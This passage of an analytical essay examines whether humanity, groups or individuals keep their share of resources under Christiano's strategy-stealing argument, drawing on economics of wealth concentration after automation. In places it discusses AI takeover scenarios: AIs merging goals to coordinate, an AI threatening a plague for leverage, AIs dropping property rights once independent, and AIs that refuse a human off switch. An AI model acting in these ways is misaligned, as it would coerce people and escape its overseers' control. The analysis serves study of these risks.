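Taylor also points out that real plans for gaining resources depend on an agent's situation. If a rival plans to build a power station on its own river, nobody else can copy that plan literally. The actions in the model therefore have to represent general methods for turning one's own situation into a plan. She thought it was not obvious how to interpret another agent's behaviour as such a method, and left the question open.

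Secrecy is also a problem, because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Taylor's copying policy still works fairly well, because each group has to keep its random draws secret only among as many players as the opponent has, so humanity does not need a secret kept by billions of people. The majority in the number game does, since more than half of all the players have to know the winning number without any outsider learning it. But the two partners in odd man in can announce their choices in advance, and the person they leave out still gets nothing. The same is true when four players unite against a fifth in the colour game.

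## Which reading a strategy-stealing argument needs

Christiano takes only a few sentences to get from people holding 99% of the world's resources to people holding 99% of the long-run future. Written out in full, his argument has six premises and a conclusion. The label on each line shows whether that line is about humanity as a whole, groups of people, or the contest between all the players.

1. *Humanity.* People hold 99% of the world's flexible influence, and an unaligned AI holds 1%.
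2. *Groups.* People can form 99 groups that each hold as much as the AI, and each group can act as one.
3. *Groups.* Whatever plan the AI follows, each group has a plan that would gain it about as much flexible influence.
4. *Groups.* Each group follows that plan.
5. *The whole contest.* Results depend on what the players do, not on who they are.
6. *The whole contest.* The total is fixed, so one side can gain only what another loses.
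7. *Humanity.* So the AI and the 99 groups all expect the same share, and humanity expects 99%.

None of these lines is about a single person. Premise 3 is the strategy-stealing assumption, and Christiano thinks the most important way it could fail is that people never learn to build aligned AI. For example, if every smart AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips, building one is useful only to someone who wants paperclips.

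All six premises can be true while most people lose everything. In the previous section, ten people copied a plan that gave one of them the whole 1%, and their group still did as well as the AI. Some groups can lose their shares too. Humanity still has 99% if ninety groups finish with 1.1% each and the other nine finish with nothing. The conclusion therefore requires human groups to be as effective as the AI only on average, which is a weaker condition than premises 3 and 4.

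Christiano doubts that copying works for everyone. Some plans gain influence by helping people who share one's values, and a rival can copy such a plan only if the rival's values are at least as common. So "a majority can steal strategies from a minority, but not the other way around". He also imagines a parliament whose obscure rules allow a clever manoeuvre that helps one set of values, while its opponents have no equivalent. A large group could keep open the option of setting up a different parliament, but one member could not. He concludes that strategy-stealing may work only for groups, and he is not certain that it works even for them.

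Plans for making money are the easiest to copy. As Christiano points out, an aligned AI can do exactly what the unaligned one does and pay the proceeds into a different account. The argument comes closest to working for each person individually in this case.

### What each person would need

To conclude that every person keeps their own share, one has to apply premises 2 to 4 to individuals and then add some more:

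- Everyone has an aligned AI, and all of these systems are equally good.
- A large holding earns no more per unit than a small one.
- Everyone saves the same fraction, takes the same risks and has the same luck.
- People do not form coalitions against each other.

A group needs only one good AI system and one competent person to direct it. The individual reading needs everyone to direct an AI, including people who would do it badly. Christiano argued in the comments under his post that a user who expects other people's resources to be more useful would want their own AI to gather those resources too. Wei Dai replied with a chess example. Someone playing against a superhuman program may see that it is getting the better positions, but can do nothing about it except let another program choose all their moves. Some people will refuse to let an AI make every decision, and they may lose some of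 their share to people who agree to it.

The size of a holding matters because some projects are expensive. A group with 1% of the world's resources can pay for a project that costs 1% of the world's resources. A person with an eight-billionth can only buy into a fund, whose managers then make the decisions. Large holdings may also be worth more per unit. If a holding's value grew with the square of its size, holdings of 60% and 40% of the resources would have 69% and 31% of the value.

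Luck can make people unequal in wealth even when their decisions are equally good. Suppose a million people have one unit each, and each stakes everything on a fair coin toss, double or nothing, ten times, with the losers' stakes paying the winners. About 977 people end up with 1,024 units each and everyone else has nothing, but the total is still about a million.

The last premise rules out the kind of alliance that left the fifth player with nothing in the colour game. Rohin Shah, another commenter, thought humanity would probably keep at least 99% if it had solved alignment, held 99% to begin with and was not infighting. To protect each person's share, "infighting" would also have to include a lot of peaceful behaviour, such as forming a cartel or voting for a tax that falls on somebody else.

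Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, and Lukas Finnveden sorted most of them under three headings in the comments. Influence may be easier to gather for some goals than others, for example because it is easier to check whether an AI is achieving them. The contest may not be zero-sum. People also want things besides influence, such as staying alive, or staying in touch with the world without going insane.

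Finnveden was thinking about humans competing with unaligned AI, but these differences also exist between people. Someone who wants to own as much land as possible can check an AI's work more easily than someone who wants a good life for her village. Someone willing to live in isolation, where nobody can manipulate them, has an advantage over someone who wants to keep seeing friends. Unlike an unaligned AI's advantage, which lowers *H*, one person's advantage over another changes only the individual shares.

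### Coordination and lotteries

Another part of premise 2 is that each group can act as one, which may be much harder for people than for machines. In a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai suggests that AI systems could merge by combining their utility functions, the numerical rankings of outcomes that describe their goals. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to make staples could build a successor that makes both, in proportion to what each contributed, but people have no way to combine their goals like this.

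In *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, Taylor shows that people need to coordinate only inside groups that hold as large a share as the opponent, so if AIs merge, each group needs more people. Suppose ten unaligned AIs hold 1% each and eight billion people split the other 90% equally. Against ten separate AIs, people can form ninety groups of about 89 million. If the AIs merge, people need nine groups of about 890 million.

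AIs might not be so good at coordinating. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, a LessWrong post from February 2023, questions whether cooperating even with a near-copy of oneself is trivial, and predicts that most AIs will end up working individually with or for some group of humans. Today's systems may also have no explicit goals to combine. Wei Dai replied that goals may become explicit as systems improve themselves, and that AIs without explicit goals could still build a successor together as a compromise.

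If AIs end up working for groups of humans, the mergers will be between AIs with human owners. Wei Dai thinks an AI that lets a human shut it down could not merge with one that doesn't. Owners who keep an off switch might therefore lose influence to owners who give it up.

Christiano's answer to the coordination problem is that people can use lotteries or shared governance. Suppose 99 people hold 1% each and an AI holds the remaining 1%. The people want different things and may get in each other's way, while the AI has one goal. The people can pool their holdings and draw a name, and the winner uses all 99% for one purpose. As in the earlier lottery among four holders, each person's expected share is unchanged, here at 1%, but after the draw one person has 99% and the other 98 have nothing.

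A person who values every extra bit of the universe equally has no objection to this lottery. Most people would object to the risk of losing everything. Suppose a person values a holding by its square root. A certain 1% is then worth 0.1, while a lottery ticket is worth about 0.01, the same as a certain 0.01%. This person would give up about 99% of their property to avoid the lottery.

A lottery also works only if everyone accepts the result. Suppose the stronger of two rivals has an 80% chance of winning a war. They could draw lots at the same odds and avoid the losses from fighting. But the stronger one could start the war anyway if it lost the draw, which would reduce the weaker one's overall chance of ending up in charge from 20% to 4%.

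Under shared governance, the 99 people could put their holdings under a council and agree that each owns a ninety-ninth of whatever it wins. This preserves the total and the individual shares as long as the council honours the agreement. If the council decides by majority vote, fifty members can divide the whole pool among themselves, taking 1.98% each and leaving the other 49 with nothing. Wei Dai objected that coordination could stay hard even in the long run and mentioned Hanson's view that governance is hard, though he said his own uncertainty covered both ends of the range.

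### When part of the prize can be lost

Premise 6 fails if the players can destroy some of what they are competing for. Wei Dai illustrates the problem with a small game in which two players, A and B, compete for a victory that at most one of them can have. Each values their own victory at 3 and nobody winning at 0. A values B's victory at 2, but B values A's victory at 0.

A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. If A presses the button, there is a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that nobody does. If A surrenders, B wins. If A passes, B gets the same three options, with a 60% chance of winning by pressing the button. If B passes too, each has a 50% chance of winning.

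If B gets the button, B will press it, because a 60% chance of victory is worth 1.8 to B and an even chance is worth only 1.5. A can predict this, so passing is worth 60% of 2, or 1.2, to A. Pressing is worth 60% of 3, or 1.8, and surrendering is worth 2. So A surrenders, and B wins without doing anything.

A could copy B's strategy, since A has the same button and moves first. But copying is a worse choice for A, who cares what happens if B wins. If A valued B's victory at zero, A would press. A would also press if the 40% chance of ruin were instead a 40% chance of the other player winning, because pressing would then be worth 2.6, passing 2.4 and surrendering 2. A surrenders because of the risk of losing everything and because A would be fairly content with B's victory.

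A person is more likely to be in A's position when the rival is another person. Most people would much prefer a future run by a human they disagree with to an empty universe. Many would see little difference between an empty universe and one full of paperclips, so they have less reason to surrender to a paperclip-making AI. But an AI's threats can still work on people who already have a lot to lose. Christiano's example is an AI that threatens to release an engineered plague, which would not hurt the AI. He notes, however, that machines depend on complex infrastructure that may be just as vulnerable.

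Christiano's reason for treating the total as fixed applies to both kinds of contest. How much of the universe anyone can ever use depends mostly on distant stars, which change over billions of years, while human decisions can speed up or delay space colonisation by only decades. He makes an exception for extinction.

However, a race for those stars could use up a large part of them. Suppose humanity has 99% of one galaxy and an AI has 1%, and they compete for a second galaxy of the same size by using up resources from the first. Each gets a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total resources used up.

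If humanity consists of 99 people with 1% each, and everyone competes separately for the new galaxy, the 99 people and the AI each do best by spending 99% of what they have. Each gets 1% of the new galaxy, so humanity keeps its 99% share, but only 1.01 of the two galaxies are left. If humanity acts as one, it does best by spending 0.09 of a galaxy, while the AI spends everything it has. Humanity then gets nine tenths of the new galaxy and owns 1.8 galaxies in total. Its share falls from 99% to 94.7%, but it has nearly twice as much as when the 99 people copied the AI.

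The united plan is hard to sustain because each of the 99 people can gain by breaking it. Someone who sticks to the plan ends with 0.018 of a galaxy, while one person who spends everything on the race as the others hold back ends with 0.092, about five times as much. Finnveden makes a similar point about public goods, which a small group can benefit from while leaving larger groups to contribute.

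So premise 6 seems weaker among humans than between humans and an unaligned AI. People care more about what happens if another person wins, and they have more to gain by cooperating and more to lose when cooperation breaks down. An argument that applies strategy-stealing to each person needs the premise to hold among humans.

### A bargain between humanity and AI

Aydin Mohseni uses the bargaining model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* to work out when humans, treated as one party, end up at least as well off as they were before AI.

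If humans get a fraction *x* of the resources, their payoff in this model is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and *s* was 1, so the payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises *s*, and humans are then as well off as before with a share of 1/*s*. If AI makes resources five times as productive, humanity's share can fall from 100% to 20% without making humans worse off. A good outcome by Mohseni's standard can therefore be one in which the collective reading is false.

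An AI that does not care about humans gives them resources only because it needs something from them. If it could produce a fraction θ of its output without human help, it gains at most 1 − θ of that output from cooperation and will not give humans more than that fraction of the resources. If humans need 20% to be as well off as before, no bargain can leave them that well off once the AI can produce 80% or more of its output alone. Making the AI more capable changes this limit only if it also makes the AI more independent. Even when a good bargain is possible, humans may not get it, because bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if the talks broke down.

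Mohseni then divides humanity into groups. If the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they underbid each other until each gets no more than it would have without a deal, however much the AI depends on what they sell. In an example he computes, a small group controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere. That group stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost fully independent, even if the AI cares nothing for humans. To stay better off, the rest of the population needs the AI to care about them a great deal, and they need this long before the AI is almost fully independent.

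Mohseni also considers AI that remains a tool. The other party in the bargain is then the people who control the AI, and how well everyone else fares depends on how much those people care about them. This is close to Christiano's 99% case, where nearly all the AI systems work for someone.

### Property law

The usual reason for expecting each person to keep what they own is that the law protects it. In a passage quoted in Wei Dai's 2019 post, Hanson compares a future with vastly more capable machines to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they mostly need a country that respects their property. If AIs use the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with humans, people could live comfortably on income from what they own.

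AIs might have good reasons to respect such a law. An AI that is far better than people at making money can get rich legally and has little need to risk stealing. Taking property from one class of weak owners could also make other owners wonder who would be next, which is one reason societies do not confiscate the savings of everyone over eighty. AI systems become obsolete too, so older systems might want a rule that protects owners who can no longer compete.

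Wei Dai replies that AIs that can merge do not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans would have no shared law to benefit from. AIs that did need laws could still write them to exclude humans, just as European settlers in North America enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from the people already living there. The comparison with old age is weaker than it looks for the same reason. Young people expect to grow old, whereas an AI may expect to become obsolete but does not expect to become human.

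Mohseni argues that rights to own property and make contracts keep an AI trading with humans only while further trade is worth more to it than breaking the rules. Once the AI no longer needs humans, trade with them is worth nothing to it. Only another AI that cared about humans, or a constraint built into the AI itself, could then enforce a law that protected them. He thinks binding commitments are most likely to work if people make them while they can still halt the move to more independent AI.

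Law has better prospects if people hold 99% of the world's influence, because their own AIs can enforce it against the unaligned AIs that hold the other 1%. But the people with the most powerful AIs would then have the most say over everyone else's property rights, and a person who owns little would depend on their restraint.

Even if everyone obeys the law, it protects what people own but not their share of total wealth, which can shrink while they get richer. For example, the retired humans Hanson describes have only a "comfortable if not central place" in a very rich universe.

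## How shares move when some owners' wealth grows faster

When some people's wealth grows faster than other people's, shares of total wealth shift. Two equations describe how fast these shares change, one for a single holder and one for humanity as a whole. Both simplify by using wealth to measure flexible influence.

### The share equations

Let *W*ᵢ be the wealth of holder *i*, growing at the rate *g*ᵢ, and let *W* be everybody's wealth added together, including whatever AI systems own for themselves. Total wealth grows at the average rate *g*. The holder's share *s*ᵢ is *W*ᵢ/*W*, and a fraction grows at the rate of its numerator minus the rate of its denominator. So each year, approximately,

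change in *s*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ × (*g*ᵢ − *g*)

A holder's share stays the same only if their wealth grows exactly as fast as the average. The individual reading requires every person's share to stay the same, so everyone's wealth has to grow at the same rate.

The average weights each holder by wealth. If humans as a group hold *H* and their wealth grows at the rate *g*_H, while AI's own wealth grows at *g*_A, then *g* is *H* × *g*_H + (1 − *H*) × *g*_A. Putting this into the first equation gives

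change in *H* = *H* × (1 − *H*) × (*g*_H − *g*_A)

The factor *H*(1 − *H*) is small when one side owns nearly everything. At *H* = 99% it is 0.0099, so if AI's wealth grows five percentage points faster than humanity's, *H* falls by only 0.05 of a percentage point in the first year. This small initial fall understates the long-run change, because the ratio of human wealth to AI wealth shrinks by the same proportion every year. AI's share rises from 1% to 50% in about 92 years with a five-point gap, and in about 460 years with a one-point gap.

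A person's growth rate depends on returns, wages and spending:

*g*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + (*w*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)/*W*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is the return on the person's wealth, *w*ᵢ is their wages and *c*ᵢ is what they spend or give away. Someone with $1,000 who saves another $1,000 from wages in a year doubles their wealth, but a salary makes almost no difference to a billionaire's growth rate. Wages are therefore the main way people with little wealth can catch up with people who have a lot.

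### One person with nearly everything

Suppose one person holds 49% of the world's wealth and an AI holds 1%, and both holdings grow at 10% a year. Everyone else holds the other 50%, which grows at 5% a year.

| Holder | Now | After 50 years | After 100 years | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich person | 49% | 89.3% | 97.1% | 98% |
| Everyone else | 50% | 8.9% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Human total (*H*) | 99% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 98% |
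| AI | 1% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2% |

In the first year everyone else loses about 1.25 percentage points, nearly all of it to the rich person, while *H* falls by only 0.025 of a point. After 50 years everyone else is more than eleven times as rich as before, but their share has fallen by more than four fifths. The collective reading is then off by one percentage point, while the individual reading has failed for everyone, because the rich person's share has risen and everyone else's has fallen.

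*H* settles at 98% because the rich person's wealth and the AI's grow at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays at 49 to 1 while everyone else's share shrinks toward zero. If the only person whose wealth grew as fast as the AI's had started with 1% instead of 49%, *H* would have settled at 50%. In cases like this, humanity's final share depends on the starting share of the people whose wealth grows fastest.

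Wealth is concentrated enough for this to matter. According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest tenth of people own three quarters of the world's wealth and the poorest half own 2%. If the richest tenth's wealth grew one percentage point more slowly, the growth rate of humanity's total wealth would fall by 0.75 of a point. The same slowdown for the poorest half, some four billion people, would lower it by 0.02 of a point. The richest 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, own over 6%, so a change in their growth rate affects the total about three times as much as the same change for the poorest half. Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) puts their average wealth at almost €1 billion, compared with about €6,500 for the poorest half.

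The top 0.001% owned almost 4% of all wealth in 1995. For that share to reach 6% in thirty years, the group's wealth had to grow about 1.4 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. If that gap continued, the group would own half of all wealth in about 190 years. But the group is defined by rank, and some of its members today were not in it in 1995, so the figures show that the distribution has become more unequal but not how much any particular owner's share has changed.

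### Why accumulation used to limit itself

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next unless wars, taxes or wasteful heirs interrupt the process. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel say they think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a future in which machines can do all the work.

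Their case against Piketty's history starts from the fact that machines need workers. As owners have accumulated more capital, each extra machine has added less, because there have not been enough workers to use it, and each worker has become more valuable. Something similar would happen if a few people owned all the oases in a desert. Each of them could get richer by digging another one, but if they all did, water would become so cheap that they would earn less between them than before, and the benefit would go to the people who drink it.

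Whether owners as a group gain or lose depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when the relative cost of workers rises. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms then use 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 2. Economists call capital and labour gross substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1.

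Suppose capital earns a third of all income, and the amount of capital doubles while the number of workers stays the same. In a standard production formula with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 0.5, capital owners' total income falls by 28%, wages rise by 44%, and capital's share of income falls from 33% to 20%. With an elasticity of 2, capital owners' income rises by 61%, wages rise by 14%, and capital's share rises to 41%.

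Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that machines do not replace workers easily. They also note that the capital share in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. If accumulation had been raising this share for centuries, that stability would be a coincidence.

### Who owns the wealth after full automation

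Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that capital is abundant and machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, but production would not depend on their work. Robots could then build more robots without running short of workers, and owners could keep accumulating capital without driving down their returns. Trammell and Patel expect capital's share of income to approach 100% under these conditions.

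This alone doesn't mean that ownership becomes more unequal. If everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and avoided sudden losses, everyone's wealth would grow at the same rate and every share would stay fixed. Income would be extremely unequal, but the inequality would not keep growing.

Trammell and Patel expect saving rates and returns to differ between owners. The rich already save a larger fraction of their income than the poor. The argument works even if another group ends up saving more, because when nearly all income comes from capital, whoever saves most persistently will eventually be among the richest.

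The rich can also earn more on each dollar, because some investments have fixed costs. Piketty found that larger American university endowments earned higher returns between 1980 and 2010. Fast-growing companies are also often private, so small investors cannot buy shares in them. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to the growing importance of assets that outsiders find hard to value, such as secret technology. Poorer people also tend to have a larger share of their wealth in their homes, and a cheap house would gain little value from automation because it doesn't help produce robots or energy.

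In a June 2026 conversation that Patel recorded with Trammell and Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, Trammell was less worried about returns. He thought ordinary investors could still buy most of the market fairly easily, and guessed it would get easier. Differences in saving seem to be the stronger part of the argument, since they would matter even if everyone held the same investments.

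Two forces that have worked against old fortunes would also weaken. Today a company's founders can become richer than its investors, so new fortunes can overtake old ones. If the entrepreneurs are AI systems, whoever owns those systems keeps the gains. Most young people also build wealth by saving from their wages, but under full automation wages would be a negligible part of income. Trammell and Patel conclude that a family that spent its fortune could hardly ever rebuild it.

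Persistence matters because even large differences in growth rates take a long time to change shares much. If a person owned a thousandth of the world's wealth and it grew at 10% a year while everyone else's grew at 5%, they would need about 148 years to own half. Nobody has lived that long, and heirs tend to spend what they inherit. In the June conversation, Patel gave another reason why the descendants of people like the Rockefellers do not own everything: before index funds, it was very hard to make a fortune grow as fast as the whole economy.

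Trammell and Patel expect owners to get better at preserving their fortunes. Family trusts can already stop heirs from spending the capital, AI systems may be able to commit to a plan more reliably than people can, and people may live much longer. Charitable foundations could also grow. American foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets each year, but this would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher. For anyone who wants to limit the resulting inequality, Trammell and Patel propose a progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries.

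### Which investors survive

Risk also affects who ends up with the largest share. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and bets on heads pay even money. Staking everything on heads each toss gives the highest average result, but only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten tosses. The table compares more cautious bettors after 100 tosses, 60 of them heads.

| Part of wealth staked on each toss | Wealth after 100 typical tosses, starting from 1 |
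|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 7.5 |
| 40% | 0.8 |

Staking 20% gives the fastest typical growth. This follows the Kelly rule, which is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. A person who stakes 40% has higher expected wealth than one who stakes 20%, but usually ends up poorer, because a few very lucky runs account for most of the expected value.

Trammell and Patel say that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, then, apart from some technicalities, the probability that people who invest roughly by the Kelly rule eventually own almost everything approaches 100%. They think a person who starts far behind and wants a significant share should take more risk than the Kelly rule recommends. Most people who do this will go bust, but Trammell and Patel see no other way to catch up.

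Economists call this process market selection. Its best-known analysis is *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), by Lawrence Blume and David Easley, which models people who choose how much to save. When people can trade against every possible risk and total output stays within fixed bounds, whether someone keeps a share of wealth in the long run depends on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs, but not on their attitude to risk. Patience and accuracy can make up for each other. Someone who believes the 60% coin is fair loses about 2% per toss relative to someone who knows the truth, and must be about 2% more patient per toss to keep up.

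The result about risk assumes that output is bounded, so it does not directly apply to an economy that robots expand without limit. It also depends on complete markets. When people cannot insure against some risks, someone with mistaken beliefs may save more because of them and drive out someone with accurate beliefs. So the claim that patient owners gain on impatient ones is better supported than any precise rule about how much risk the winners will have taken.

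### Economists' objections

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that capital's share of income will reach 100%. He sees two ways it could happen. Machines could become perfect substitutes for workers in everything, or capital could keep growing without limit while workers still earned something. The second way requires the return on one more machine to stay forever above the rate at which machines lose value plus the return people demand for waiting to spend their money. This must hold however many machines already exist.

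Rapid progress makes this harder by making old machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, new machines must always earn more than 33% a year. If returns ever fall below that, accumulation stops, perhaps when capital earns 70% or 80% of all income and workers earn the rest.

This is a good objection to the claim that labour's share must go to zero. It is weaker against the claim that ownership concentrates, because Albrecht uses capital's share of income to measure inequality, a simplification he says he would like to drop. He also assumes that all savers are equally patient. Suppose some want a 3% return for waiting and others want 5%. Once the patient savers have pushed the return down to 3%, the impatient ones will spend their capital until they have only their wages. Capital's share of income can stop at 70% while one group comes to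 own all the capital.

In the conversation with Patel, Imas objected that people eventually have enough. If they tire of what machines can produce, he said, returns on capital fall and the rich have less reason to keep investing. He added that the great industrialists of the past built libraries. Patel replied that they did this because they were going to die. Trammell said that there have always been people with an almost unlimited appetite for wealth, but that their heirs and foundations dispersed the fortunes.

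Imas is probably right about most people, but a few exceptions are enough for selection to work if they can keep their fortunes growing for long enough. One exception is a utilitarian who wants to create as many happy minds as possible and would never run out of uses for capital.

Satiation can keep wages high even if machines can do everything. Trammell gives an example in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), in which consumers get satisfaction from *K* units of machine-made goods and *L* units of human services, such as live concerts:

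*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

In this example, machine-made goods can give a person at most ten units of satisfaction, and human services at most one. When each person has one unit of machine-made goods and one of human services, 9% of spending goes to human services. If the supply of human services stays at one unit per person, their share rises to 52% when each person has five units of machine-made goods and to 99% with ten. This happens because machine-made goods become so plentiful that one more is worth almost nothing, while human services such as concerts stay scarce.

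Trammell still expects labour's share to fall, because machines keep producing new kinds of goods and people have limited time for concerts. Some spending also pays for contests, such as wars and lawsuits, in which each side wants more than its rival. He adds that even one person who always wants more capital could in principle push capital's share to 100% by accumulating it. But if labour's share did stay high, people without capital could still acquire some by working, which would slow the concentration of wealth.

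### If AI systems save for themselves

In *Dos Capital*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows if one grants all of Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but he thinks they left several important ones unstated. In his view, humans also have to remain the main owners of capital, control their own decisions and invest sensibly even though machines can outthink them, and property rights have to hold at any scale, up to the ownership of galaxies.

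His central objection is that AI systems allowed to own capital would end up with all the capital, because the best returns would go to AIs told to seek them. In the second share equation, this means *g*_A stays above *g*_H until *H* reaches zero. Trammell and Patel's explanation of why the most persistent savers win applies equally to machines. Patel made the same point in June, suggesting that an evolutionary process would favour whatever kind of agent grows fastest, human or not.

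An AI that seeks returns for its owner adds to the owner's wealth, and so to *H*. AIs' own share rises only if they hold capital for themselves and their wealth grows faster than that of people who have AIs of their own. If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, people can get the same returns as AIs. They would still be at a disadvantage because they spend money on their lives, while an AI might reinvest everything.

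If humans and AIs earn the same return but humans spend an extra 1% of their wealth each year, *H* falls from 99% to about 98.4% after 50 years and 97.3% after 100, and it approaches zero if growth never ends. Christiano called the advantage of a more patient AI a one-time loss for humans. That is about right if competition for resources ends within a century or so, but not if growth continues indefinitely at different rates.

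A very rich human who spends almost nothing can stop *H* from falling to zero, as the 49% holder did in the example. This saving protects humanity's total but reduces everyone else's share of it.

### Income, wealth and consumption

People's shares of income can change even when their shares of wealth don't. Suppose ten people own all the capital and live off it, while ninety people work and own nothing. If the ten owners' fortunes grow at the same rate, nobody's share of wealth changes, so the individual reading is completely true when measured by wealth. But if automation cuts wages from 65% of income to 5%, the workers' share of the world's income falls by 60 percentage points.

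A smaller share of income does not necessarily make people poorer in absolute terms. If total income grows thirteenfold, 5% of it is worth as much as 65% of the original total. In a model by the Yale economist Restrepo (2025), wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, even as labour's share of income approaches zero.

The share held by the poorest half of humanity depends heavily on whether we measure income or wealth. According to the World Inequality Lab, they receive less than 10% of income and own only 2% of wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone earned the same return, their share of income would also fall to 2%, without any change in who owned what.

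Trammell and Patel compare US Gini coefficients, which run from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient for income before redistribution is 0.42. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The US coefficient for wealth is 0.75, and Trammell and Patel estimate that it is well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They expect companies to gain much more from automation than houses do.

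Strategy-stealing arguments concern flexible influence, and the ability to work is arguably a form of it, since workers can change what they do and save what they earn. If future wages are valued like future income from capital, the ninety workers held 65% of all influence before automation and 5% afterwards. That probably overstates their loss, because nobody can sell forty years of future work at once to buy a company. Counting only property would show no loss, because the workers never owned any.

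*Dos Capital* includes a reply by the economist Tom Holden, who argues that people should care about unequal consumption rather than unequal wealth. Mowshowitz mostly agrees for ordinary situations and says he would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and no ageing in a world where other people owned galaxies. He gives more weight to the worry that great wealth turns into political power.

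Consumption is a poor measure of influence over the long-run future, because people who want that influence have a reason to save. In the 49% example, suppose everyone earns a 10% return, the rich person and the AI spend nothing, and everyone else spends half their return. Everyone else then does all of the world's consuming every year, but their share of its wealth falls from 50% to 9% and eventually approaches zero.

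## Firms and states as holders of shares

People control much of the world's wealth through companies and governments, so "everyone keeps their share" could mean that each firm or each nation keeps its share. That differs from saying that each person keeps their share or that humanity keeps its total share.

Suppose two firms with 4% and 6% of the world's wealth merge, and their owners get proportional stock in the new company. Neither old firm has kept its share, because neither exists any more, but nobody is richer or poorer. Conversely, a firm can hold 10% for fifty years while its founder buys out all the other owners. The firm could also hold its 10% while AI systems inside it start spending the money on their own goals, which would reduce humanity's total, *H*, as well.

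Listing firms alongside people also counts some wealth twice. If one woman owns all of a company that holds 10% of the world's wealth, a list that includes both adds up to 110%. To get shares that add up to 100%, we have to trace what each institution holds to the people (or AIs) behind it.

### Tracing a share to people

In a hypothetical example, a firm receives 10% of the world's income after tax, and a state receives another 10%. The firm then replaces its workers with machines it owns, and the state automates its offices and its army.

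| Who gets the income | Before (% of world income) | After (% of world income) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 6 | 0 |
| Managers | 1 | 1 |
| Owners | 3 | 9 |
| **Firm's total** | **10** | **10** |
| Citizens, as services and benefits | 9 | 3 |
| Rulers and their allies | 1 | 7 |
| **State's total** | **10** | **10** |

The firm and the state keep their shares, while the workers and the citizens together lose 12 points. The workers lose because the firm no longer pays wages, and the citizens lose because the rulers decide to spend less on them, which automation allows but does not require.

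Owning part of the firm would partly protect the workers. If they held a fifth of the stock, their income would fall from 6.6% to 1.8%, so they would lose almost three quarters of it instead of all of it.

Flexible influence is about who makes decisions, which tracing income does not show. Someone with 51% of a firm's voting stock gets 51% of the dividends but can usually decide what the whole firm does. If they instead own 51% of a holding company that owns 51% of the firm, they get only 26% of the firm's dividends and still control it. Likewise, citizens under a generous dictator might receive nine tenths of what the state spends but have no say over any of it.

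### When wages stop

Christiano thinks a company's influence mostly goes to people as wages and dividends. If so, someone who only wants to know *H* can mostly ignore companies.

More income goes to workers as wages than to owners. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century. If wages disappear, that leaves dividends and the rise in a firm's share value when it reinvests its profits, both of which go to owners.

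In the comments under his post, Christiano says he expects an aligned AI to carry out requests such as making money and then ensuring that the user will "remain in control of that company and its profits". An AI that did this well would protect an owner's share, but an employee of the same company has no such control to protect.

Income can move from workers to owners without advanced AI. Goshen and Levit (2021) describe forty years in which American wages stalled although productivity rose. Over the same period, institutional investors replaced individuals as the main owners of the stock market, and a few of them now hold large stakes in most US corporations. Goshen and Levit argue that the two trends are connected. Institutional investors also make it harder to trace profits to individual people, because a fund is itself an institution. A worker with a pension may get back some of their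 firm's profits as a saver, but the fund's managers usually cast the shareholder votes.

### Why institutions needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that wages were only part of what people got from being useful. Companies and governments could not function without ordinary people, so they served them fairly well. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to stop as AI takes over the work.

They describe two ways people keep institutions working for them. One is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The other comes from institutions' reliance on human work and thinking, which is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. Losing wages would weaken both. Strikes have no force when machines can do the strikers' jobs. Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, and consumers mostly have money because they work. Without wages, they would have less to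 spend, and businesses would have less reason to please them.

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make governments more responsive. A state that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. They write that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law, and that this was a substantial factor in the move to democracy two generations later.

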